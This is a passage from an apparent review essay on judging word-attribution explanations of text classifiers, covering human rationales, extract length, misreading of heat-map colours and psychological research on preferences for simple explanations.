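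Sinha and colleagues stress that most of the correlations are statistically significant, but this is a weak test because the usual HateXplain test set has about 1,900 posts. With that many, any correlation above roughly 0.045 is significant at the 5% level. Comparing the correlations with the baselines is more useful, and it raises the question of why random targets correlate with entropy at all.

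Text length is the likely reason. Longer posts tend to have both higher entropy, by the formula of Bhatt and colleagues, and higher divergence. For example, an explanation that divides its weight equally among four words of an eight-word post has an entropy of 2 bits. Its divergence from an even spread, by the common Kullback–Leibler formula, is 1 bit. If an explanation divides its weight equally among eight words of a 32-word post, both figures are higher, at 3 bits and 2 bits.

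By that formula, the divergence from an even spread is log n − H, where n is the number of words and H is the entropy. Among posts of equal length, the divergence falls as entropy rises, with a correlation of −1. So if the uniform baseline is an even spread, its positive correlation can only come from differences in length. Sinha and colleagues could have removed this effect by comparing the 24 explanations of each post with one another, since these share the same length and human rationale.

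### How a narrow target rewards concision

The strict result is too strong for length alone to explain, but part of it may come from the arithmetic of pooling. Suppose three annotators explain why "I had a bad day" is negative. The first marks "bad", the second "bad day" and the third "had a bad day". Strict pooling keeps only "bad", while relaxed pooling keeps all four marked words. Average pooling gives "bad" three votes out of seven, "day" two, and "had" and "a" one each.

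The next table compares these targets with the made-up explanations used earlier to illustrate entropy. Sinha and colleagues do not name their divergence measure, so the table uses the share of an explanation's weight that would have to move to other words to match the target.

| Explanation | Entropy (bits) | Relaxed target | Average target | Strict target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 0.9 on "bad" | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
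| C: 0.9 on "I" | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| A: half on "bad" | 1.96 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Even spread | 2.32 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

B is closest to the strict target, A to the average target, and the even spread to the relaxed target. The explanations and the annotators' marks are the same in all three comparisons, so which explanation best matches people's marks depends only on the pooling rule.

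A concise explanation still has to stress the right word, as C's poor scores show. But if it does, concentrating the weight further automatically brings it closer to a narrow target. For example, squaring the weights in A and rescaling them to add up to one keeps the words in the same order of importance, so it adds no new information about which words matter. Yet the entropy falls from 1.96 to 1.12 bits, and the distance from the strict target falls from 0.50 to 0.22, while the distance from the relaxed target rises from 0.35 to 0.56.

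The shuffled baseline does not correct for this. When the target is a single word chosen at random, a concise explanation gains as much from its rare hits as it loses from its frequent misses, so by the measure in the table all four explanations would be 0.8 from the target on average. The low shuffled correlation of 0.10 confirms that the explanations' position matters. But the gap between 0.10 and 0.70 partly reflects how often the classifiers' top words coincide with the words that every annotator marked, and partly the arithmetic, which favours the concise explanation because they do.

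Hate speech makes such coincidences likely. Mathew and colleagues found that three of the most often highlighted words, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts. Annotators and classifiers would probably both pick out a slur. Strict pooling may also have changed which posts counted. If no word in a post was marked by everyone, the pooled rationale is empty, so an explanation can't be compared with it. Leaving such posts out would favour posts with one obvious word. Sinha and colleagues do not report how they handled these posts.

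According to the poster's heading for this experiment, simplicity tends to align with human rationales, whereas the abstract of *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* states that simpler explanations "need not align with human rationales". The two claims are compatible, since a tendency allows exceptions like C, but they leave readers with opposite impressions. The abstract fits the results better, because the heading's claim clearly holds under only one of the three pooling rules, the one with the strongest built-in advantage for concise explanations.

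### People mark different words

The choice of pooling rule would matter less if annotators marked the same words. On HateXplain they often don't. According to Muscato and colleagues, agreement on the rationales is 0.49 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the labels it is 0.42. They also report that two annotators' marks overlap by 0.35, meaning that of all the words either one marked, both marked about a third. (They print the name of a Portuguese dataset beside this figure, but it evidently belongs to HateXplain.)

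Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts that a classifier had labeled differently from the annotators. They judged 335 of the original labels problematic, such as "normal" for a post that insulted people for their identity. The rate across the whole dataset is probably much lower, since they reviewed only posts with such a mismatch. When a label is wrong, the annotators' rationale supports a wrong answer.

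People also mark different words when they agree on the label. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked six groups of annotators (younger and older Black, Latino and White people) to choose labels and mark the evidence for them. One of their three datasets was SST-2, the film-review sentences used in Sinha and colleagues' annotator study. They looked only at the 152 sentences that all six groups had labelled the same way. The overlap between two groups' marks, measured by F1, ranged from 0.52 to 0.64.

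Annotators marked about 30% of the words in these sentences, so random marking would give an F1 of roughly 0.30. Roughly corrected for chance, the scores of 0.52 and 0.64 fall to about 0.31 and 0.49. It is therefore unsurprising that the annotators in the preference study agreed only modestly on which heat map was more appropriate.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also compared the groups' marks with explanations of 16 language models. On customer reviews, the explanations matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group. The same was true on film reviews, except among White annotators, where the explanations matched the younger group better. An explanation's score against human rationales therefore depends partly on who supplied the rationales.

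The evidence that these differences are between groups rather than individuals is weaker. Each sentence had one annotator per group, so the study can't compare disagreement between groups with disagreement within them. For SST-2, each group had only 26 people. The 16 models are not 16 independent tests, because they were all compared with the same marks. Whatever its source, the disagreement between individual annotators is enough to make their marks an unreliable standard for judging explanations.

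How annotators mark the words also affects agreement. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for rationales on SST-2, far above the rough figures for the six groups. But its two annotators were checking words that a language model had already selected, and people agree more easily when they check suggestions than when they choose words independently. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech benchmark in three languages, annotators marked the posts again after extra guidance sessions, which raised agreement. They may have become more careful, or they may have learned a shared convention that ordinary readers don't follow.

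The problem remains when people rate a finished explanation. Muscato and colleagues showed five annotators 40 HateXplain posts with the words a classifier had highlighted, and found low agreement in their ratings. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale. The post contains no slur, and its hostility depends on what the reader takes it to imply.

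### What rationales are still good for

Despite all this, human rationales have practical advantages. Once annotators have marked a text, researchers can use it to score new classifiers and attribution methods with little extra work. In a study like the one with three annotators, researchers have to recruit people again for every new set of heat maps. Scores based on human rationales are also repeatable, which helps a team tell whether a change to its software made the explanations better or worse.

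Individuals mark different words, but average intuitions about words can be quite predictable. Qu and colleagues had five people judge the sentiment of each of 600 words. The averaged judgments correlated at 0.91 with estimates from BART, a language model not trained on the task. Qu and colleagues propose that developers use such estimates to find weights that will puzzle readers and add explanations for them. In their study, participants who saw the pie chart with example reviews or typical phrases understood the words better and trusted the system more.

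Mathew and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on rationales showed less unintended bias against the communities that hate speech targets. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) uses rationales in training to make explanations more plausible, and studies how much this reduces classification performance.

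HateXplain's rationales, however, are an incomplete test for bias. Hate-speech classifiers commonly flag harmless posts for naming a group that is often attacked. Annotators highlighted words only in hateful and offensive posts, so harmless posts have no rationales to compare with the classifier's explanations. In hateful posts, annotators often mark the group's name themselves, so a biased classifier's explanation would look appropriate.

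## Sensicality: can a reader reconstruct the reasoning?

A heat map can highlight the same words a reader would have chosen and still not give the reader a reason for the label. Sensicality, which Sinha and colleagues asked about, is therefore closer to the purpose of an explanation than appropriateness is, because someone who can follow how a classifier reached a label can also notice where it went wrong.

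However, the annotators only said which explanation seemed easier to make sense of. Sinha and colleagues don't describe asking them to write down the reasoning they had reconstructed, or comparing that reasoning with the classifier's behaviour.

Sensicality measures only whether a reader feels that an explanation makes sense. It doesn't measure whether the reader can use the explanation to solve the classifier's task (for example, to tell whether a review is positive) or to predict the classifier's output, which is simulatability. The annotators tended weakly to find concise explanations easier to make sense of (a correlation of 0.27), but this doesn't show whether those explanations would help anyone do either.

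### How the feeling can mislead

Suppose a badly trained classifier labels every sentence containing "I" negative and every other sentence positive. For "I had a bad day", explanation B, which stresses "bad", seems sensible and would help a reader judge the sentence correctly. But the same reader would also expect the classifier to label "She had a bad day" negative, and it would label that sentence positive.

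Explanation C, which stresses "I", would not help a reader judge the mood of the sentence, but only C would lead them to the right prediction for "She had a bad day".

Few classifiers are this odd, so a sensible-looking explanation will often help with prediction too. But making an explanation read better does not by itself make it more useful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model took the piece of evidence that an attribution method ranked highest and rewrote it as fluent prose. GPT-5-mini then used that prose to predict another model's answers, and did only slightly better than with no explanation. A language model is not a human reader, but the result suggests that fluent wording adds little if the underlying evidence is thin.

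### Judging a review from part of its text

Some systems explain a label with an extract, a set of words copied from the text, instead of a weight for every word. Developers usually train these systems to keep the extract as short as possible, partly because they assume that people understand short extracts more easily. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption. The paper points out that developers had been giving up accuracy to keep extracts short. One earlier system was right 84.0% of the time when it used less than half of each text, compared with 91.0% when it used the full text.

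To vary the length, Shen and colleagues built LimitedInk, which has two parts. An identifier reads the whole text and selects a set share of its words, and a classifier then labels the text from those words alone. Let mᵢ be 1 if the extract includes word i and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving aside an overall constant, training tries to make this total as small as possible:

prediction loss + a × Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| + b × ‖sort(m) − m̂‖

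The prediction loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The sum counts the places where the extract starts or stops, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words. The last term controls the length by sorting the zeros and ones and comparing them with m̂, a list that contains exactly the desired number of ones. The constants a and b weight the two penalties.

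Suppose the target is two words for the ten-word sentence "the plot drags but the two leads are simply wonderful". The extract "simply wonderful" starts once and runs to the end of the sentence, so its continuity penalty is 1. The extract "drags … wonderful" starts, stops and starts again, so its continuity penalty is 3. Both extracts meet the target, so neither has a length penalty, but adding "leads" to either would give it a length penalty of 1. The continuity penalty therefore favours the more readable extract, which here also leaves out the reviewer's complaint.

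LimitedInk chooses the words of an extract jointly, whereas earlier systems commonly chose each word independently. Shen and colleagues wanted the choice to reflect context, such as a "not" before an adjective. They trained a separate version for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. On film reviews, the best version kept half the text and reached an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a classifier given the full text.

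In their user study, Shen and colleagues showed people only the extracts from 100 film reviews, with ellipses of random length in place of the hidden words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. Longer extracts make guessing easier whichever words they contain, so the researchers also made extracts from random passages, with the same number of words and a similar number of separate pieces. No worker saw two versions of the same review. The 110 workers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each, or about 585 judgements for each of the ten combinations of length and method.

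When shown 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's extracts and 63% with random passages, compared with 50% for guessing. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest extracts are not the best for human understanding. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that 10% extracts are worse than random passages, because a two-point gap could easily be chance with this many judgements.

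Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between LimitedInk and the random passages (p = 0.02), but their test compares the average label that workers chose (positive coded as 1, negative as 2), not how often they were right. The standard deviations they give, 0.71 and 0.54, are too large for a list of ones and twos, whose standard deviation can't exceed about 0.5. Workers could also mark an extract as empty, and a third code for that answer may explain the figures.

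The longer extracts give clearer results. The table shows the workers' F1 scores on negative reviews.

| Share of the review shown | LimitedInk's extract | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

LimitedInk's selections start to help at 20%, and the improvement levels off near 40%. Earlier work on the same reviews mostly used extracts of 10% to 30%. The improvement levels off less clearly for positive reviews, where the score still rose from 0.81 at 40% to 0.85 at 50%, so 40% is a rough figure even for this dataset.

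That figure doesn't apply to heat maps of single sentences. If each word in an extract counts equally, cutting the extract from 50% of a text to 10% lowers the attribution entropy by log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, whatever the text's length. But a tenth of a 300-word review is 30 words, which has an entropy of 4.9 bits. Even the shortest extract in this study is broad compared with the sentences that Sinha and colleagues used. Their annotators could also presumably read the whole sentence under the shading, while Shen and colleagues' workers could not see what the extract had left out.

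### Why "life-affirming" misleads

In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model correctly labels a film comment positive from a fifth of its words, including "life-affirming". However, the hidden word before "life-affirming" was "not", so the reviewer liked the film for some other reason.

A person who sees only the extract will easily make sense of it and guess the right label, but will also think the reviewer holds an opinion that the reviewer explicitly denied. The extract would still score well on both sensicality and accuracy.

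The extract might even be faithful. If the classifier responds to "life-affirming" and ignores the "not" before it, the reader should know, because the classifier may well misclassify a comment that criticizes a film as "not life-affirming." An extract without the "not" hides this weakness, while a heat map of the full text would reveal it by shading "life-affirming" brightly and leaving "not" white. That heat map could be just as concise as the extract, so the missing context, rather than the concentration of weight, misleads the reader.

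### Understanding the review or the classifier

The main weakness of the user study is that Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the model's label always matched the true label. They say the workers predicted the model's labels, but the instructions asked for the sentiment of the review, and a worker who didn't think about the model would have scored just as well.

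The results therefore show how much of a review people need to see to judge it, rather than how much they need to see to understand the classifier. The random passages don't solve this problem, because they control only for the number of words. When LimitedInk's extracts outperform them, the selected words carry more information about the reviewer's opinion, which would be true of any sensible selection.

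A study can distinguish understanding the classifier from understanding the text only where the classifier makes mistakes, so it needs a good number of them. If the classifier labels a glowing review negative, someone who understands only the review will answer "positive", while someone who understands the classifier will answer "negative". *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did ask participants to predict a model's output on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, and had them label the texts without explanations first as a baseline. But the methods under comparison were between 80% and 90% accurate on these texts, so a participant who always gave the true label would match the model on at least 16 of the 20 texts in each set. Only the other two to four texts per set could show that an explanation had taught anyone something about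 the model.

The problem also affects tests that use language models in place of people, which researchers have adopted because large human studies are hard to run. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) says in its subtitle that these simulators "can bypass explanations". A capable language model can usually classify a film review without the explanation it is supposed to be testing.

### Misreading the colours

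An extract at least makes clear which words it includes. Readers of a heat map have to judge how important each word is from its shade, and they do this inaccurately. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. Schuff and colleagues had chosen the shades at random, and differently for each worker. If people read heat maps as intended, only the word's shade should affect its rating.

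The shade had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because the coloured box behind a longer word is bigger. Words got lower ratings in long sentences and when other words in the sentence were darker. One worker gave "Best" a 2 because the words around it were a deeper red.

Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings than their shade alone would predict. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people partly answered the easier question of which words they themselves found important. One worker gave a full stop shaded red only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important.

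If that is right, readers will tend to mentally correct an explanation that doesn't make sense. Someone looking at explanation C might see "I" as less important than its colour indicates, and "bad" as more important. The explanation would then seem more reasonable than it is. This would be most harmful when the classifier has a fault, because the colours that look wrong are the ones that would reveal the fault.

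Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with German sentences and a fact-checking task, and again with English reviews and weights from Integrated Gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, similar study on Wikipedia sentences. The table shows which features, other than the word's own shade, had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

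| Feature | English reviews, random weights (50 people) | German sentences, random weights (25) | English reviews, Integrated Gradients (60) | Wikipedia, random weights (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Point reached in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
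| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only word length had an effect in every study. Jacovi and colleagues found that effect again with 36 other people and weights from SHAP. The effect of sentiment did not reappear with Integrated Gradients, so the idea that readers repair explanations needs more evidence. However, the Integrated Gradients study may have been too small to detect the effect, because it divided its 9,000 ratings among three kinds of display, leaving 3,000 for the ordinary heat map.

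Jacovi and colleagues also found that a word's colour affects how important its neighbours look. In the experiment with random weights, a strongly coloured word tended to make an unrelated neighbour look less important. But when two words formed a unit, as in "New York", a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" look more important too. The pattern differed somewhat with SHAP weights, and Jacovi and colleagues attribute the difference to dependence between SHAP values.

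These effects imply that two heat maps with the same attribution entropy can look different. If 0.9 of the weight falls on "disappointing" in one sentence and on "bad" in another, the entropy may be identical, but the longer word gives the first sentence far more red. Contrast with neighbouring words might make a concise explanation look more concise, and spillover within a phrase might make it look broader. None of these researchers asked people to compare concise and broad heat maps, so the net effect is unknown. Still, people cannot reliably infer the weights from looking at a concise heat map.

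Changing the display helps a little. In the study with Integrated Gradients, Schuff and colleagues also showed the weights as a bar chart, with one bar of equal width for each word. The effect of word length practically disappeared, but most of the other effects remained, including the effect of a word's rank in its sentence, which they had expected the bars to remove. They also adjusted the colours to compensate for the errors their statistical model predicted. This removed the drift in ratings over the session, but replaced the distortion from word length with a different one that was just as large.

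People may not like the bars either. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study of word highlighting in medical documents, participants generally found bar length less helpful than shading, although visualisation research ranks length as easier to read accurately. The bars also scored worst for effort and frustration, though the differences were small. The average effort score was 56.5 for bars and 54.3 when the brightness of the words showed their weight. Even so, measuring sensicality by asking which display is easier to make sense of could well favour the one that people read less accurately.

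### What longer explanations cost the reader

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could predict the model's own output from a different kind of explanation. Participants saw the entire model as a list of rules, such as which foods to recommend in which situation. Anyone who applied the rules correctly could work out the output. The rules concerned the tastes or illnesses of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew, as readers of film reviews can.

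Lage and colleagues asked people to predict the model's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decide whether changing one detail about the alien would change whether it was correct. The rule lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, two of them on length, but more than half of all participants failed the practice questions. That left 69 people in the length experiment with medicines and 59 in the one with food.

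Each additional line added 1.17 seconds to the response time with medicines and 1.01 seconds with food. It also raised the difficulty rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale. Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore cost people about 8 or 9 seconds and 0.4 points of perceived difficulty. It had no significant effect on how often they were right. (Lage and colleagues write that the effect on time was significant only for food, but by the p-values in their results it was the one for medicines that passed their strict threshold.)

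Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, which partly explains why explanation length had no effect on accuracy. People who had trouble with a long list could take more time. Readers in a hurry might make more mistakes with longer explanations.

Lage and colleagues found that intermediate concepts slowed readers more than length did. These concepts are combinations of conditions that a reader must work out before applying a rule. Each one added about 6 seconds, as much as five or six more lines. A heat map has no such concepts, but the reader must still work out the role of its words, which may take more effort than the number of shaded words suggests.

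The comparison with heat maps is limited because a list of rules can be the whole model, so a shorter list means a simpler model, and the reader has to go through every relevant line to get the answer right. A heat map shows the influences on one decision, and the reader can skip the faint words. Each length experiment also used only six hand-written rule lists. People found longer explanations harder to use but used them just as well as shorter ones, and that finding does carry over. People asked a sensicality question would presumably have favoured the short lists, but those who preferred them would have been no better at predicting the model.

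### Highlights that speed readers up

Highlighting may help more when it directs people to the right part of a text that they can still read in full. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), people read the passage that contained the answer to a question and judged whether a system had answered correctly. They took a median of 322 seconds without highlights and about 21 seconds less with them, and the odds of a correct judgement rose by about 27%. This is consistent with the idea that highlighting well-chosen words saves effort without reducing understanding, although the improvement was in judging whether the answer was right, not in understanding how the system had found it.

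*HoT* (2025), a more recent study, had a language model highlight the facts in its answers that it had taken from the question, and gave people two minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. People took about 47 seconds with highlights, almost a quarter less than without them. But highlights also tended to make people believe that an answer was right, which helps them judge correct answers but misleads them about wrong ones.

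People show the same confidence when an explanation gives weights for features. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on 200 people, using simple models whose explanations were certain to be accurate. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it didn't address. Feature importance was among the easiest to understand, but also among the most likely to lead people to accept conclusions it didn't support. People who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

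These models did not process text, but readers of a heat map could make the same mistake. A reader who sees 0.9 of the weight on "bad" may conclude that the sentence would become positive without that word, or that "bad" counts against a review wherever it appears. The weights for one sentence don't establish either conclusion. Readers may be more likely to draw such conclusions from a concise heat map than from a broad one, because one bright word looks like a complete reason. Xuan and colleagues did not vary concision, so this is a guess.

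Other researchers have concluded that word weights are unsuitable for reconstructing a line of reasoning. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) examines how to explain the detection of fake product reviews. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the words that matter to a classifier often mean little to a reader. In interviews, ten people described how they judge a review, for instance by whether it contains details of real experience and whether its emotions are plausible. Naveed and colleagues then had language models write explanations based on such criteria and compared them with highlighted words in a study with 166 participants. Participants rated the written explanations higher on understandability, satisfaction, trust and help with decisions.

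The explanations clearly succeed on sensicality, since people could follow their reasoning. But Naveed and colleagues designed them around how the participants reason, and a classifier trained on word patterns may work quite differently. Someone could agree that a review lacks personal detail and still be unable to predict which reviews the classifier will flag next. To test whether the explanations help people make such predictions, the researchers would have to show participants more reviews, including some that the classifier gets wrong, and ask them to predict its classifications.

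## Why people lean towards simpler explanations

The three annotators only slightly preferred concise heat maps. Psychologists have found much stronger preferences for simple explanations of illnesses, and have tested where those preferences come from. But they usually measure simplicity by counting causes, not by how weight is divided among words, so their findings may not carry over to heat maps.

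### One disease or two

Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) described a woman who had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms. The alternative needed three causes: she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. People rated pregnancy higher, whether they judged how good the explanation was or how probable.

Participants in Read and Marcus-Newhall's study may have chosen the single cause because it was likelier. Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that three separate conditions seldom occur together. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked people how probable each cause was on its own. In every scenario, the product of the three estimates was lower than the probability people had given the single cause.

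Lombrozo invented diseases on a planet called Zorg to separate the effect of simplicity from that of probability. An alien named Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Treda could have Tritchet's alone, or Morad's and Humel together. When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. Of these, 39% said one disease was more likely than two, while only 17% appealed to simplicity itself.

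Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease, using different numbers for each of eight groups. In the most extreme case, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 610 had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. The chance of having Tritchet's syndrome was 50/750, or about 7%. If the other two diseases were independent, the chance of having both was (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67%. The pair was therefore about ten times as likely as the single disease, yet over a third of that group chose the single disease. Across all eight groups, 71% chose it, although two diseases were the more likely explanation in six of them.

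Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason people prefer simpler explanations. Most of the students (69%) could solve a problem that required combining two probabilities, and those who solved it were not significantly more likely to choose the explanation with two diseases.

Lombrozo found that the choices roughly fit a simple formula, in which the single disease gets a fixed bonus:

odds of choosing one disease = 4 × (probability of one disease ÷ probability of two)

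When the two explanations are equally likely, the formula gives odds of 4 to 1, so we would expect 80% of people to choose the single disease. When two diseases are twice as likely as one, the odds in favor of the single disease are 2 to 1, or 67%. The bonus of 4 is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6.

Lombrozo interprets the bonus as a belief that simple explanations are more probable to begin with. This interpretation treats the share of students who chose the single disease as if it were one person's degree of belief. But the students were asked which explanation was most satisfying, so some may have picked the single disease without thinking it more likely. About 12% may also have misread the scenario, for instance by assuming that a disease that doesn't cause spots prevents them. Without these students, the bonus falls to about 3.

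In a later experiment, Lombrozo found that people gave up the simple explanation when the evidence clearly showed that the complex one was more probable. When the evidence was less clear, people who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was.

### More probable or more satisfying?

*Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) tested whether people prefer simple explanations because they think them more probable. Its two studies each had 233 adults and used similar alien diseases. Some participants rated how probable each explanation was, and others rated how satisfying it was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

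In one study, participants also estimated how common each disease or pair of diseases was and how often it would produce the symptoms. In the other, the researchers gave participants figures taken from the first group's estimates. The table shows how many points higher people rated the simple explanation, after allowing for the estimated or given figures.

| Rating | People estimated the figures | People received the figures |
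|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27.6 | 13.3 |
| Satisfaction | 27.7 | 23.7 |

Giving people the figures halved the advantage that simpler explanations had in perceived probability, but did not significantly affect satisfaction. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people use simplicity to estimate probabilities that are hard to work out, but also value it for other reasons, such as ease of processing.

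The satisfaction ratings are closer to what Sinha and colleagues measured, because they didn't ask their annotators which heat map was more likely to be correct. If people respond to heat maps in the same way, telling them that a broad explanation is more accurate might convince them that it is, without making them like it more.

A later preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, questions whether the number of causes matters. The bias towards one cause disappeared when the researchers described the two-cause explanation more accessibly, or when participants had seen several similar scenarios. Neither change affected the number of causes, so people may have preferred whichever explanation was easier to process.

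The preprint also reports that people did not underestimate how common the complex explanation was. They made mathematical errors that favoured it. The averages from 2022 hint at the same thing. Participants estimated that 33% of aliens had the single disease and 23% had the pair. That looks like a bias towards simplicity, but if each participant thought the three diseases equally common and independent, the estimates for the pair should have averaged about 18%. (The figure is higher than 33% of 33% because people's estimates varied widely.)

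Another preprint, *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, tested whether simplicity is a mental shortcut. Across two studies, 766 participants judged whether a one-cause or a two-cause explanation was more likely, aiming to be either accurate or efficient. They used simplicity more when aiming for accuracy. They generally combined it with information about probability, and judgements that drew on simplicity tended to be slower and more accurate.

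If people used simplicity only to save effort, they should have relied on it more when aiming for efficiency. The two preprints are still compatible, because people can treat a small number of causes as evidence for an explanation, often correctly, and also overrate an explanation because it is easy to take in. Readers could favor a concise heat map because it is easy to process, even if they have no view about whether it is accurate.

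### When people want more causes

Stories about alien diseases leave out most of what makes real events complicated. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) instead used explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions, and from other websites. According to the Psychonomic Society's commentary *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, the topics ranged from history to public health and law, and participants rated each explanation for overall quality and for specific qualities such as simplicity and coherence.

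*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and reports that people gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to those with more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. The Psychonomic Society's commentary *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* attributes the preference to people having learned that such events usually have several causes. For example, a plant needs good soil, sun and water, so naming only one of them would poorly explain why it thrives.

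However, explanations collected from websites differ in many ways at once. Ratings were also higher when the writer seemed more expert, and an expert may well write a longer answer with more causes. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that adding a cause to an explanation would make people like it more.

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) wrote scenarios with either one or three relevant details about an event. People generally preferred more complex explanations, and the preference was stronger for the more complex events. Readers may likewise want broader heat maps for longer or more mixed reviews.

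The preference for simplicity also depends on how causes produce their effects. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults who compared a simple and a complex explanation under one of three causal structures. The preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when one cause, or two causes together, could produce a single effect. Under the third structure, participants preferred the complex explanation.

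A classifier's label is a single effect, and a heat map attributes it to one word or several. This is closer to the case where people modestly preferred the simpler explanation than to Treda's two symptoms. The strong preferences in the alien experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much people will favour concise heat maps, even if the same psychology applies.

### Explanations of machine decisions

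Studies of automated decisions are closer to the case of classifiers, although the three described here involve explanations of systems that don't classify text. In all three, many people chose something other than the simplest explanation.

Blom and colleagues studied Consensus, a system that uses formal logic to draw conclusions, for example that a ship is fishing illegally. They turned its proofs into ordinary prose and shortened them by removing repetitive logical steps, background facts, and the rules that connect facts to conclusions. They recruited 123 people online to rate pairs of shorter and longer explanations for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness, and kept the answers of 111.

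People generally rated the longer explanation higher, but this depended on what it added. Restoring the repetitive steps made no significant difference, and 65% of those who compared the two versions said the longer one added no helpful information. Opinions on background facts were mixed. Some readers wanted to know about humidity in an explanation of thunderstorm asthma, but people saw no need for a heatwave explanation to mention that 35 degrees is more than 25. The connecting rules were more useful, and one participant called an explanation of fog "disjointed" without them.

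Blom and colleagues conclude that coherence, meaning how well the causes fit together, drove people's satisfaction. This is plausible, but removing the rules also made the explanations shorter, so the study can't fully separate the effects of coherence and length. They also say that people did not receive the most complex version well, but this conclusion rests more on written complaints about repetition than on the ratings, which were about the same as for the version without the repetitive steps. Five people with a defence background gave broadly similar answers, but that is too small a group to show whether experts differ from the public.

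A heat map has no equivalent of the connecting rules. It can shade "not" and "good", but it can't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". If people want coherence, neither removing faint shading nor adding more will provide it.

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) compared explanations that listed three or six features, such as websites a person had visited before seeing an advert. The explanations also differed in format and in how specific the features were, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each difference affected people's choices. One study covered adverts and refused loans, and another covered granted and refused loans for laptops and houses. The table shows how often a person with average preferences would choose six features over three if the explanations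 were otherwise alike, calculated from the model's published estimates.

| Decision | Respondents | Would choose six features |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advert | 216 | 66% |
| Loan refused (first study) | 216 | 72% |
| Laptop loan granted | 241 | 68% |
| Laptop loan refused | 233 | 52% |
| Mortgage granted | 242 | 67% |
| Mortgage refused | 244 | 64% |

The preference was statistically significant in every case except the refused laptop loan. The respondents chose for a fictitious consumer, so their own preferences might differ. Six features is also a short list, and people might well have rejected a list of thirty. If all the features carry equal weight, going from three to six raises the attribution entropy by only one bit.

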